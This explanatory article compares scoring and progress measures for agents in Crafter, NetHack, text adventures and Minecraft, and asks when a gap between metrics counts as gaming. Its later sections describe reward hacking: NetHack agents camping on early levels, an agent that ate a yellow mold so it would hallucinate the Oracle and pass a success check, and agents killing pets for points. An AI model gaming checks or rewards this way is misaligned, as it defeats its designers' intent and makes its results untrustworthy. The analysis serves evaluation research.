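| The success rate is well above the chance baseline | Random actions alone do not explain the unlocks | Whether the agent pursued the achievement or got it as a by-product |
| The agent repeats the unlock on new maps | Its behaviour produces the unlock reliably | Whether the unlock was its goal |
| The agent uses what it unlocked, such as a pickaxe to mine | It can build on the unlock | Whether it had that use in view beforehand |
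| The unlock matches a plan stated earlier | The agent named the goal in advance | Whether the plan led to the unlock |
| The behaviour changes when researchers change a rule or remove a reward | The behaviour depends on that rule or reward | Whether the agent understands why |

The strength of a single unlock as evidence depends on how often a random agent gets it. Hafner's random agent collects a sapling in half of its episodes, so it would collect at least one in 97% of five-episode tests. One sapling is therefore almost no evidence against purely random action. The same agent eats a ripe plant in fewer than 0.05% of episodes, so one ripe plant is good evidence, since random action would produce it in at most one such test in 400.

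Researchers also have to decide what counts as random. In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, the random agent does nothing on 47.5% of steps, to match how often people acted. It therefore acts on fewer steps than an agent that chooses evenly among all the actions.

An achievement's success rate can hide a skill if agents often unlock the achievement by chance. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) trained a PPO agent for 100 billion steps in Craftax-Classic. It woke up in 90.9% of episodes after 131,000 steps and in 91.7% at the end. The finished agent may well have slept because its energy was low, but its success rate was almost the same as when it had barely started learning.

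An agent can fail the test of use and still be skilled. Δ-IRIS almost never made a tool from its iron, but it collected iron far too often for luck to be the explanation. Collecting iron earns a point by itself, so the agent could learn to do it without learning what iron is for. Use also depends on opportunity. Diamonds are scarce, and after 10 billion steps, Naderi and colleagues' agent made an iron pickaxe in 96.6% of episodes but mined a diamond in only 30.5%.

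Comparing unlocks with plans is easiest for agents that write their plans down, as SPRING did. For other agents, researchers can look for something like a plan inside the network. Moon and colleagues froze the image-processing part of their PPO agent and trained a simple classifier on its output to predict the next achievement in an episode. The classifier was right 44.9% of the time. Guessing evenly among the 22 achievements would be right 4.5% of the time, although always naming a common one would do better. The median probability the classifier gave to the correct achievement was only 0.24. The network therefore held some information about the next achievement, but this does not show that the agent was aiming for it. For example, a player who has no wood and is standing in front of a tree will probably collect wood next, whether or not it planned to.

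Changing the plan and seeing whether the agent's unlocks change is a stronger test than checking whether the unlocks match the plan. In *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes a program that sets goals for a PPO agent and gives each a priority. Removing the priorities lowered the agent's score after 10 million steps from 43.9% to 35.3% and its return from 14.9 to 13.9. The priorities therefore affected what the agent unlocked, at least on average over five training runs.

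### Planting and eating a sapling

Naderi and colleagues list their agent's success rates at several points in training, so readers can follow the sapling achievements from near-random play to skill. All rates in the table are percentages.

| Training steps | Wake up | Collect sapling | Place plant | Eat plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | 90.9 | 33.9 | 25.7 | 0.0 |
| 1 million | 91.9 | 93.7 | 85.1 | 0.0 |
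| 10 million | 84.5 | 97.7 | 96.4 | 0.0 |
| 100 million | 83.0 | 97.4 | 97.4 | 0.0 |
| 1 billion | 87.6 | 88.4 | 88.4 | 3.3 |
| 10 billion | 91.5 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 20.3 |
| 100 billion | 91.7 | 100 | 100 | 52.8 |

At 131,000 steps, the agent collected and planted saplings less often than Hafner's random agent, so chance can explain these unlocks. By a million steps, it did both far more often than the random agent, and on a new map each time, so collecting and planting had become skills.

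Planting a sapling is not evidence that the agent knew what to do with it. At a million steps, the agent planted in about 91% of the episodes in which it had a sapling, compared with 89% for the random agent. Any agent that carries a sapling for long enough will probably plant it, because planting is one of its 17 actions.

Eating the plant is a better test of use. At 10 million and 100 million steps, the agent planted in over 96% of episodes but never ate the plant. Planting earns a point by itself, so there is no reason to think the agent was growing food. By 1 billion steps, it ate a ripe plant in about 4% of the episodes in which it planted, and that share rose to 21% at 10 billion and 53% at 100 billion.

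Hafner's experts ate a ripe plant in 8 of their 100 games, a third of the 24 in which they planted a sapling. They rarely ate plants partly because they rarely tried to grow them. The 10-billion-step agent ate plants in a larger share of its episodes, but it succeeded less often once it had planted a sapling.

PPO also trains a network to estimate how much reward will follow from the current situation, and Naderi and colleagues used that estimate to test what the agent had learned about ripeness. They took 1,883 moments just before the agent ate a plant and changed only the plant, from ripe to unripe. The estimate was higher for the ripe plant in 99.3% of cases, by 0.65 on average, so the network had learned that a ripe plant is worth more at that moment. But every moment came from an episode in which the agent succeeded, and the test doesn't show whether the agent plants saplings in order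 to eat them later.

In 69% of 10,000 test episodes, the 10-billion-step agent died by walking into lava, usually when its food, water or energy was nearly gone. Half of its episodes lasted 632 steps or fewer, which leaves little time for a sapling to ripen. When Naderi and colleagues trained another agent with a two-point penalty for dying, it stopped walking into lava and ate plants more often. The original agent's low rate of eating plants therefore came partly from its deaths in lava rather than from an inability to grow plants.

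A more direct test of purpose would drop the point for planting and keep the point for eating. If the agent still planted, it would be doing so either for the food or out of a habit that further training would remove.

The evidence comes from one training run per reward scheme. Every success rate at 100 billion steps is a multiple of 1/36, so these rates probably come from only 36 episodes. The true rate for eating plants could therefore be anywhere from about 35% to 70%, though even 35% is far above chance.

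### Which achievements are hard, and which matter?

Eating a plant was the rarest achievement among Hafner's experts, and Naderi and colleagues count it and collecting a diamond as the two hardest. But Zhou and Garg (2023) list it as easy in *Learning Achievement Structure for Structured Exploration in Domains with Sparse Reward*.

Zhou and Garg probably list eating a plant as an easy achievement by mistake. They define an achievement as easy if IMPALA, a standard reinforcement-learning agent, reaches it in more than 1% of episodes. They count 17 easy achievements but name 18, and the extra one appears to be eating a plant, because it is missing from their full list of 21 achievements. Their version of the game also ends after 100 steps without a new unlock, which would make it difficult to wait for a sapling to ripen.

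Under their definition, defeating a zombie is hard, like making the iron tools or collecting the diamond, although Hafner's Rainbow agent did it in 40% of episodes. In their version of the game, attacks do nothing until the player is strong enough to kill the creature in one blow, so the player needs better weapons first. An achievement's difficulty therefore depends on the rules and on which agent is used as the standard.

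How much an achievement matters depends on the purpose of the test. Jian and colleagues test whether models that read images can find their way to resources on a map, so they drop all three sapling achievements, which a player can complete in one place without exploring. That is reasonable in their version of the game, which has no hunger or monsters, so a player would only have to wait for the plant to ripen. In the standard game, the player would also have to survive and protect the plant.

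Qi and colleagues rank achievements by how deep they are in the chain and how much they help with later ones. They describe waking up and placing a plant as achievements that do not help later exploration. This is not strictly true of placing a plant, because a player must place a plant before eating one. But neither achievement directly helps a player reach a diamond, and Qi and colleagues are mainly interested in long chains like the one that leads there.

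When Wu and colleagues called SPRING's plant-eating "less important", they were therefore judging what an agent should be doing. That does not show the unlock was accidental, because a player can pursue a minor achievement skilfully or reach a major one by accident.

### Children, adults and agents in the same game

*Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* compares people and agents who had no instructions about what to achieve. The researchers recruited 51 children aged 6 to 12 at a museum and 24 adults at a university. They analysed 26 of the children, all at least eight years old. They excluded the rest because the game was too hard for younger children, and because some children did not finish an episode or had too much help from onlookers. Everyone watched a short video about the controls and could then play for up to 20 minutes, without seeing a score.

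The researchers also trained three kinds of agent for a million steps each, with 13 runs per kind:

- NovelD, which earns reward for crossing from familiar situations into new ones, an approach based on information gain
- APT, which earns reward for visiting as wide a variety of situations as possible, a measure of entropy
- Reward, which earns almost the same reward as Crafter's standard agents

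Besides the number of achievements a player unlocks per episode and the number it ever unlocks, the study measured breadth, depth and how much of the map the player visits. Breadth counts achievements level by level and stops at the first level the player has not completed. Depth records how far down the chain the player's deepest achievement is. A player who makes stone tools but never collects a sapling would do well on depth and badly on breadth, because the sapling belongs to the first level.

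Adults did better on average than NovelD and APT on all five measures, and better than children on every measure except breadth. The Reward agent matched the adults on achievements per episode, the measure closest to what it was trained to increase. The agents needed over 100 times as many steps as people to reach similar performance.

Most of the players had played Minecraft before (77% of the children and 54% of the adults), so prior knowledge probably explains some of their speed. The researchers also removed five advanced actions to fit the game onto a controller, and people played between 5 and 28 episodes, so some had more chances than others to unlock each achievement at least once. The results are a better guide to early exploration than to Crafter as a whole.

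The children's speech is a small test of whether plans and unlocks go together. Among the ten children who spoke to themselves at least five times, those who spent more of their remarks on goals, such as "I need meat!", unlocked more achievements per episode (a correlation of 0.8). Asking questions showed no such correlation, nor did stating goals among adults. The sample is very small, and the researchers call the analysis exploratory. Stating goals may help children focus, or children who know what to do may talk about it more.

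Agents without any task reward have since improved. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (Mohamed, Ji and colleagues, 2026) introduced C-TeC, which rewards an agent for reaching situations from which the future is hard to predict. In Craftax-Classic it unlocked more achievements than random play, RND and two other exploration methods, and in Crafter it clearly outperformed ETD, a similar method that rewards distance from situations the agent has already visited. The Craftax-Classic totals are sums of success rates, so the improvement there does not depend on the extra weight Crafter's score gives to rare unlocks. But a higher total does not show which unlocks the agent was pursuing, since C-TeC gives it no goal of unlocking anything in particular.

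### Discovery and mastery

The best reason to count incidental unlocks is that learning often begins with them. An agent that has never mined a diamond has no diamond reward to learn from, and an accidental success gives it something to repeat. On this view, the score measures discovery because it gives most credit for the first few successes. The return would then measure mastery, since it keeps rising at the same rate as the agent becomes more reliable.

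For example, the agent of Naderi and colleagues raised its success rate at eating plants from zero to 3.3% by a billion steps and to 52.8% by 100 billion. The first 3.3 points provided only 6% of what plant-eating eventually added to the return, but 37% of what it added to the sum of logarithms behind the score. At a billion steps, plant-eating would already have added substantially to the agent's score, although the agent learned to do it well only later.

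Zhou and Garg built a method on this idea. It records the play of an IMPALA agent, sorts the rewarded moments into separate achievements, and identifies which ones regularly precede others. It then learns how to reach each known achievement and explores from there. IMPALA alone never reached the four hard achievements, while the new method reached them in 49.3% of episodes on average and mined a diamond in 4.2%. It was slightly less reliable on the easy ones, at 92.5% against IMPALA's 93.9%. These averages imply that unlocks per episode rose from about 16.0 to 17.7, while the score nearly doubled, from 38.5% to 75.5%.

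Moon and colleagues also train their PPO agent on past unlocks. It learns to recognise the same achievement in different episodes and to predict the next one. This training raised both its score and its return.

However, both methods need more than one lucky success. Zhou and Garg's method sorted all 17 easy achievements with over 99% accuracy when it had a million steps of recorded play, but was less accurate with 200,000. An achievement that appears only once gives such a method very little to learn from. Some frequent unlocks also don't become more frequent with training. For example, Naderi and colleagues' agent woke up about as often at the end of training as at the start.

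The argument from learning also applies only to agents that can learn. If a language model neither trains nor keeps any memory between episodes, a lucky unlock in one episode cannot help it in the next. The unlock still raises its score by as much as it would for an agent that is about to learn the skill from it.

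## Do other games separate points from progress in the same way?

Points and progress also diverge in NetHack and some text adventures, but for different reasons than in Crafter. Researchers use Crafter's reward to train the agent and its score to evaluate the agent afterwards, but both count the same unlocks. In the dungeon game NetHack, the reward usually comes from the game's own points, and researchers use a separate measure to check progress. A NetHack player can gain points without getting closer to winning, and can win with relatively few points. Some text adventures also give points for things the player doesn't have to do.

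### What earns points in NetHack

NetHack is a single-player game that draws its dungeon in text characters. To win, the player must descend through about 50 levels, retrieve an amulet and carry it back up, which players call ascending. The game generates new levels for each playthrough, and a character who dies cannot come back. A winning game can take hundreds of thousands of steps.

According to Paglieri and colleagues, NetHack's in-game score rises when the player kills monsters, identifies objects, eats food, collects gold and items, or wins. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020), which made the game available to learning agents, notes that kills and levels descended dominate the score early on.

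That paper also defines a task in which the reward at each step is the increase in the in-game score since the previous step. Over an episode, these increases add up to the agent's total points, so the return equals the in-game score. The gap in NetHack is therefore between the score and how close the agent is to winning, not between return and score as in Crafter.

### The 2021 challenge

*Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition to build an agent that could win NetHack. The competition drew 631 submissions, and the organisers tested each finalist on 4,096 games with varied starting characters. They ranked entries by number of wins, then median in-game score, then mean in-game score.

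No agent came close to winning, so their median scores determined the ranking. If an agent's five games end with 1,000, 3,000, 5,000, 9,000 and 60,000 points, its median is 5,000, and would still be 5,000 if the best game had scored a million. Crafter's score instead gives rare successes extra weight.

Several agents played in ways that helped their median score. Some deliberately ended a game after passing a certain in-game score, because further points would not help and the evaluation had a time limit. Others stayed on the top levels of the dungeon, where weak characters such as healers and tourists were safer. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising behaviour by AI systems, describes high-scoring agents from the challenge as camping on early levels and killing monsters there, which earned a lot of points. The team behind the best neural-network entry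 attributed most of the in-game score to fighting.

An agent that never leaves the top levels cannot win, however many monsters it kills, and it may not survive for long either. Hambro and colleagues found that many agents starved to death. They suspect that staying on the top levels contributed, because agents that don't explore run out of food.

The best agent followed hand-written rules and had a median of 5,300 points. When it played a Valkyrie, one of the easier characters, it scored more than 30,000 points in about one game in 20. It reached dungeon level 10 about as often, but usually in different games.

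### Do points usually track good play?

Hambro and colleagues acknowledge that the in-game score does not directly measure progress towards a win, but argue that it generally reflects good play. A player can win with as few as 12,200 points, but in a sample of 20,000 games that people won, the average score was 6.98 million, more than a thousand times the best agent's median.

These figures show that winners usually have far more points than the agents did. They are much weaker evidence of whether an agent with 5,000 points is closer to winning than one with 3,000, which is the kind of comparison the challenge had to make. Some of a winner's points also come from the win itself, so the average overstates how many points a player needs before winning.

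Points are not a reliable sign of a win, even among the best players. Hambro and colleagues mention experts who try to win with as few points as possible. A player can win with 12,200 points, while a Valkyrie with 30,000 may have seen less than a fifth of the dungeon.

The ranking was a reasonable way to choose between agents that could not win. It put wins first, so an agent with one win in 4,096 games would have ranked above any agent with none, whatever their medians. But taking risks to win brings little benefit when an agent is nowhere near winning, and the median gave builders a reason to make their agents play safe.

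### How BALROG measures progress

Paglieri and colleagues decided against using the in-game score for the NetHack part of BALROG, their benchmark for language models. They replaced it with a measure based on records of human games:

1. For each game, they recorded the deepest dungeon level and the highest experience level that the player reached, and whether the player won. The experience level reflects how strong the character has become.
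2. For each dungeon level, they calculated how likely a player who reached it was to win. They did the same for each experience level.
3. They set the starting level at 0% and a win at 100%.
4. They look up both of an agent's levels and take the higher percentage as its progress.

If $d$ is the agent's deepest dungeon level and $x$ its highest experience level, then

$$\text{progress} = \max\big(P(\text{win} \mid \text{dungeon level } d),\; P(\text{win} \mid \text{experience level } x)\big)$$

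Dungeon levels run from 1 to 50 and experience levels from 1 to 30 in the measure that Paglieri and colleagues use.

The early levels are worth very little. In the best game of the original tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro reached dungeon level 3 and experience level 4. The model averaged 0.48% over five games, with a standard error of the same size. This is possible only if four of the games scored zero, so the best game must have scored about 2.4%.

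Although the measure has weaknesses, it ignores gold and other points that don't bring the player closer to winning. It also avoids hand-picked weights, because each level's value comes from the human records.

An agent can dive, or descend quickly without becoming strong enough to survive. In *Agent Plasticity*, Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) let language models play NetHack repeatedly and keep notes and tools from earlier games. In one game, Claude Opus 5.5 dug down to dungeon level 11 while still at experience level 1, and died with 576 points. A later game ended with 25,822 points. The low in-game score describes the first game better than BALROG's measure, which would give it as much credit as a game in which a human reached level 11 with a strong character.

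The measure can also reward camping, even though it might seem to discourage it. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) tested the language model Gemma-4-31B with ordinary game commands. The deepest dungeon level it reached averaged 1.05 over 64 games, so it left the first level in at most three of them. Its progress still averaged 1.45%. The first level counts as 0%, so nearly all of that progress must have come from experience levels.

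Taking the lower of the two percentages would deny credit to both divers and campers. Another option is to estimate the chance of winning from each combination of dungeon and experience level, but few human games would include unusual combinations, such as dungeon level 11 with a beginner's experience level.

Going deeper is not always progress either, because the dungeon branches. When GPT-5 could use the ready-made routines that Cupiał and colleagues wrote, it entered the Gnomish Mines, a side branch, in 47% of games. Descending there does not bring the player closer to the amulet.

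An agent's progress percentage is based on how often people who got that far went on to win, and those people played the rest of the game with human skill. GPT-5's average of 4.64% with the routines therefore doesn't mean it would win about one game in 22.

### When points and progress agree

Cupiał and colleagues report the in-game score, BALROG's progress and the deepest dungeon level. They tested 14 language models without training them in the game. Each model played with three sets of actions: single game commands, 78 routines for tasks such as exploring or fighting, and a mixture of the two. On average, switching from commands to routines multiplied the in-game score by 3.8, progress by 2.9 and depth by 2.4.

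The in-game score and progress also rank the models almost identically. With the routines, they put 89 of the 91 pairs of models in the same order, and the differences in the other two pairs are within the margin of error. This supports the organisers' view that points usually track good play, at least among agents not trained to collect points.

Cupiał and colleagues then trained two smaller models using the change in the in-game score as reward. Their results for Qwen-3.5-4B show the effect of rewarding an agent directly for points.

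| Qwen-3.5-4B | In-game score | Progress (%) | Deepest dungeon level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single commands, before training | 36.3 | 0.29 | 1.17 |
| Single commands, after training | 334.9 | 1.94 | 1.54 |
| Routines, before training | 215.9 | 1.49 | 2.45 |
| Routines, after training | 674.5 | 4.36 | 5.51 |

When the agent used single commands, training raised its in-game score ninefold but took it less than half a level deeper. The trained agent scored 55% more points than the untrained agent with routines but ended nearly a full level shallower. Points and depth rank these two agents in opposite order. Both differences are much larger than the reported errors, though the trained agent's errors come from only three training runs.

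BALROG's progress measure does not show this reversal. The trained agent is ahead there too, presumably because it had reached higher experience levels. Whether its extra points were a sign of progress therefore depends on whether one values a stronger character or a deeper descent, both of which a player needs to win.

With the routines, an agent trained on points improved on all three measures and got more than twice as deep as before. Descending also earns points, and it is much easier when the agent can choose a routine that walks to the stairs and takes them. So points are most misleading when fighting near the start is the easiest way to earn them. Hafner had a similar worry about agents of limited ability in Crafter.

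All of these agents were still in the early game, where kills and descent dominate the in-game score. The close agreement between the measures may not hold for agents that get much further.

### Optional points in text adventures

In a text adventure, the player reads a description of a scene and types commands such as "open door". *TEXTQUESTS* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on 25 text adventures made by the company Infocom in the 1980s. Some can take people more than 30 hours to finish.

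The games award points, but Phan and colleagues consider them a weak guide to how close a player is to the end. The designers often used points to reward exploration or encourage replaying. *The Witness*, for example, has as many as 30 endings.

Phan and colleagues instead labelled each game's checkpoints, the puzzles and milestones a player has to pass to finish it. An agent's progress is the highest percentage of checkpoints completed at any point in a run of up to 500 steps, and the benchmark result is the average over the 25 games. The highest percentage matters because agents can return to an earlier saved position to try something else, which would undo the checkpoints passed since then.

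In *Moonmist* and *The Witness*, a player can finish the game without getting the maximum score. Someone judging by points would conclude that this player had left part of the game unfinished. In a game that rewards exploration, another player might gain points while stuck on a puzzle that blocks the way to the end.

Choosing checkpoints also requires judgement about which steps are necessary, and this is harder to judge in a game with many endings. Each checkpoint counts equally, however hard it is to reach, so the measure resembles Crafter's return more than its score.

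An agent can complete most of a game's checkpoints without finishing the game. With the games' official hint booklets, GPT-5 completed 70.0% of checkpoints on average but finished only five of the 25 games. GPT-4.1 averaged 37.5% and finished none, while Qwen 3 Thinking averaged 29.8% and finished one. A single finished game is little evidence that Qwen is better, but it shows that the two measures can rank models differently. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may get further.

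The result tables list progress and finished games but no in-game scores, so readers cannot check how often points would have changed the ranking. The instructions may have encouraged some models to collect points, because they include the maximum score as well as the goal of finishing the game.

### Depth, breadth and hidden information in Minecraft

*EviCraft* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for language-model agents in Minecraft, measures depth and breadth in separate tasks. In Survival, the agent's goal is to get as far as it can towards opening the portal to the game's final region. In Discovery, its goal is to obtain as many different items as possible, in any order.

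Survival has 22 milestones, which its designers valued at 10 to 300 points each. Wood and stone are near the bottom, iron and diamond in the middle, and the portal at the top. An agent's points equal the value of the highest milestone it has reached so far, not the sum of all those it has reached, so a minor milestone adds nothing after a more valuable one. In Crafter, by contrast, collecting a first sapling late in an episode still raises both the return and the score.

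The main Survival measure averages these points over an hour of game time and divides by 300, so it also rewards speed. An agent that reached a milestone worth 90 points halfway through and got no further would score half of 90/300, or 15%. The designers chose the point values themselves, so Yi and colleagues also report how many runs reach each milestone, much as Hafner lists success rates.

Discovery counts the different items an agent has held, including any it later used up or lost. An item found by luck counts as much as one the agent could get again, but it adds only one to the count.

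Their experiments reveal a problem that can't be detected from either measure alone. Minecraft agents often use tools such as a command to mine a certain kind of block. In many systems, the tool searches all the terrain the game has loaded, including ore buried out of sight, and walks the agent to the nearest match. The language model can therefore get a diamond without looking for one.

Yi and colleagues ran the same agents with and without this hidden information, in ten worlds with five runs in each. In the restricted version, tools could use only what the agent had seen or touched.

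| Agents and tools | Runs that reached a diamond |
|---|---|
| Three mid-sized models, restricted tools | 32–40% |
| Three mid-sized models, tools with hidden information | 76–94% |
| Strongest model, restricted tools | 72% |

The strongest model reached a diamond less often than any of the three weaker models did when their tools gave them more information. Researchers who compare agents with different tools could easily mistake a difference in information for a difference in ability. For two of the models, removing only the requirement that blocks be in view closed 93–96% of the gap in the Survival measure.

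In Discovery, the hidden information helped mostly with items that depend on buried resources or on creatures. It raised the number of items from buried resources by 27–93%, but the number gathered on the surface by only 7–15%. An agent that can't find iron can still collect flowers in Discovery, but it can't get any further in Survival. The same obstacle can therefore lower depth far more than breadth, for reasons unrelated to how either measure averages its results.

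### How the causes differ

The difference between these games is clearest for a player who succeeds at everything the game requires. In Crafter, such a player unlocks all 22 achievements in every episode and gets the maximum return and score. The two measures differ only in how they weight the unlocks of an imperfect player.

A NetHack player can win with 12,200 points or with several million, so perfect play does not imply a particular score. Points are a proxy for what researchers care about, and an agent can raise them by fighting near the surface without learning to win. Averaging the points differently would not fix this. Researchers need separate evidence, such as depth together with experience level, and only a win proves that an agent can finish the game.

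A player can finish a text adventure without earning every point, because some points aren't needed to reach the end. Researchers can exclude those points if they can agree on which steps are necessary. In Minecraft, points and progress can match completely and still overstate what the model can do, if its tools did the searching. Researchers would have to change the tools to find out whether this has happened.

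## When does a gap between two metrics amount to metric gaming?

A gap between two metrics amounts to gaming when people or a training process raise one of them in ways that do not serve its purpose. Incidental unlocks in Crafter usually do not count as gaming, because nobody trained the agents to raise the score. Researchers who choose between agents by score can still end up favouring lucky ones. NetHack provides a much clearer case of gaming, in which an agent trained to find a certain character learned to hallucinate it instead.

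### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

Goodhart's law is the observation that optimising a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a goal, tends to produce unwanted results. Skalse, Howe and colleagues trace it to a 1975 paper on British monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart (*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, 2022). They give the example of universities that rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective and improve their ratings.

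In reinforcement learning, the same problem is called reward hacking. Training raises the agent's reward, but the agent does badly at what its designers wanted. In one well-known case, an agent in a boat race went round in circles collecting bonuses instead of following the course. The failure can also come late. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments in which the proxy reward used in training and the true reward rose together for a while, then the true reward collapsed while the proxy kept rising.

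### Hackable pairs

Skalse and colleagues define when such a reversal is possible. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the average returns of a policy $\pi$ under two reward functions. The two functions are hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then improves the result by one measure and worsens it by the other.

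Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. If the robot's reward counts only the attic, the reward is hackable, because cleaning the attic earns more reward than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner. If the reward counts the attic and the bedroom, no set of rooms earns more reward than another while being worth less to the owner.

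That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, averages 0.5 points on both measures. A robot that cleans only the kitchen earns no reward but is worth 1 point to the owner. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when every policy is allowed, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

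Crafter's return and score meet the definition. The steady agent from the earlier example could raise its score from 14.3 to 16.1 while its return fell by 0.26. Among published agents, RND scores higher than random play but has a lower return.

Strictly, the definition covers only reward functions, and Crafter's score is not one. Suppose one agent always unlocks 11 of the 22 achievements and another always unlocks the other 11, ignoring the rules that link them. Each scores 9.0. A third agent that tosses a coin before each episode to decide which of the two to copy has a 50% success rate on every achievement, so it scores 50. A reward function would give the third agent the average of the other two agents' results. The general proof therefore doesn't carry over to the score, but the definition extends to it naturally, and the reversals do occur.

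### Why a reversal is weak evidence

Almost any two measures form a hackable pair, so finding one is little evidence about a particular agent. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict. Under it, a policy that solved climate change but left the dishes dirty would make a dishwashing reward hackable, though no agent is likely to discover that policy while learning to wash dishes. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which agents trained on deliberately imperfect rewards hacked them in only five of nine settings.

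The definition is also symmetric, so it does not identify which measure has failed. In the robot example, we can tell by comparing each measure with what the owner wanted. In Crafter, return and score are both proxies for ability, so a reversal between them does not show which one failed.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes two further requirements for a definition of reward hacking: it should apply only to proxies that were reasonable to begin with, and it should set a level of true reward below which the result counts as hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the resulting definition, which it credits to Laidlaw and colleagues. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. It is hackable if the policy that scores highest on the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

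Crafter's score would probably pass this more lenient test, with the score as the proxy, the number of unlocks as the true measure and random play as the reference. The score never exceeds the average success rate, so an agent with score $S$ must average at least $22 \times S/100$ unlocks per episode. Random play averages 2.28 unlocks, so any agent that scores above 10.4% must beat it. Park and colleagues' C-VPT, with a score of 97.7%, must average at least 21.5. The two measures can diverge most among weak agents, since a score of 2% guarantees only 0.44 unlocks per episode.

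### Where the pressure comes from

For a gap to count as gaming, there must also be pressure on the metric. It can come from:

- the agent's training, if the metric is part of the reward
- the agent's own choices, if it knows how it will be scored and acts on that knowledge
- researchers, if they choose methods, settings or runs by the metric, or headline whichever number looks best

The builders of the NetHack agents that stayed on the early levels, for example, knew that median points would probably decide the ranking.

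A metric can be badly flawed without anyone gaming it. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examines τ-bench, which tests language-model agents on customer-service requests. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the benchmark accepts an empty response to these as correct. An agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks, more than the 35% passed by an agent based on GPT-4o.

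The do-nothing agent isn't gaming τ-bench, because nobody optimised it for anything. Like random play in Crafter, it shows how much of a result requires no skill. However, an agent trained on τ-bench's pass rate could well learn to give up more often, which would be gaming.

Optimizing hard for a metric is also harmless when the metric has no flaw to exploit. Training pushes Crafter agents hard towards a higher return, and most of what they learn, such as how to mine iron, is what the return is meant to reward.

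### Incidental unlocks and lucky agents

Crafter rewards every unlock equally, so an agent trained on that reward has no incentive to favor the unlocks that would raise its score most. If it happens to unlock a rare achievement, it has not gamed the score. The same is true of SPRING, unless its answers showed it pursuing rare achievements to raise its score, which nobody has reported.

A language model that knew the scoring formula could try to exploit it by attempting different achievements in different episodes instead of repeating the ones it does best. Whether that counts as gaming depends on what the score is for. The agent would show the breadth that Hafner wants to reward, but someone using the score to find a reliable agent could reasonably call the strategy gaming.

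The pressure in Crafter more often comes from researchers. Suppose they try ten changes to an agent, none of which makes a difference. Every version unlocks the same 13 achievements in every episode and each of five others, independently, in 5% of episodes. The researchers test each version on five episodes and keep the one with the highest score.

The median version unlocks only one of the five rare achievements, and if it does so once, it scores 16.6. The best of the ten versions will, more often than not, have unlocked at least three, which gives it a score of 22.2 or more. The researchers would see an improvement of about a third where there is none. If the best version unlocked three rare achievements once each, its return would be only 0.4 higher than with one such unlock, or about 3%.

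The selection in this example favours whichever version was luckiest, and a score that weights rare unlocks heavily makes the luck look like a large gain. This happens even though nobody has cheated and the agents have no access to the score. Testing the chosen version again on new maps would remove the advantage it got from luck.

### The agent that hallucinated the Oracle

In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) used the language model Llama 2 to help train agents to play NetHack. NetHack often displays a short message about what has just happened, such as a door opening. Llama 2 compared pairs of these messages and chose the one in each pair that suggested better play. The researchers trained a small network to turn these preferences into a reward, called the intrinsic reward, which they could use alone or add to the reward for a particular task.

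In one task, the agent had to find the Oracle, a character more than five levels down in the dungeon. It received a reward of 50 for finding her and nothing for getting closer. Klissarov and colleagues knew of no earlier method that had made meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations. Their agent, trained on both rewards together, succeeded in about 30% of games.

When they looked at how it played, they found that it almost never left the first level. It had learned a different route to the reward:

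1. It survived for thousands of steps until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen.
2. It killed the mold and ate the corpse, which made it hallucinate. A hallucinating player sees monsters as other creatures.
3. It found another monster and did not attack it, even if the monster attacked first.
4. If it survived for long enough, the monster eventually appeared to be the Oracle, and the task's success check passed.

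The check passed whenever a character that appeared to be the Oracle was nearby, so a hallucinated one was enough. This case meets every condition for gaming, because success was part of the reward, training made the behaviour more common, and the behaviour had nothing to do with travelling down to the Oracle. Collecting a sapling incidentally in Crafter differs on all of these points. In particular, Crafter records the unlock only if the agent has actually collected a sapling.

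Klissarov and colleagues call the cause "misalignment by composition", where two rewards can each lead to acceptable behaviour alone but to bad behaviour when an agent optimises their sum. The intrinsic reward taught the agent to fight and survive, and the agent could use those abilities to exploit the task reward. An agent trained only on the task reward never found this exploit.

That explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not show that the task reward was safe by itself. The agent trained only on it made no meaningful progress, so it may have been too weak to reach either the Oracle or the hallucination. The success check was flawed from the start, and a more capable agent might have exploited it without any intrinsic reward.

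In two further experiments, the agent solved the task without the trick. When the researchers reworded the Llama 2 prompt but kept its meaning close to the original, the agent learned to go down the dungeon and find the real Oracle. They also changed the check so that success counted only if the agent was not hallucinating, and their method still solved the task, though less often. The original 30% success rate was therefore a poor measure of how well the agent could find the Oracle, although the method had some ability to do so.

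The in-game score also encourages odd behaviour. An agent trained on it killed its own pet in 99.4% of games, because the kill earns points and stops the pet from killing monsters that the agent could kill for points. An agent trained only on the intrinsic reward killed its pet in 33.4% of games, with wide variation between runs, and still achieved a higher in-game score than the agent trained on that score.

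### One model, three estimates

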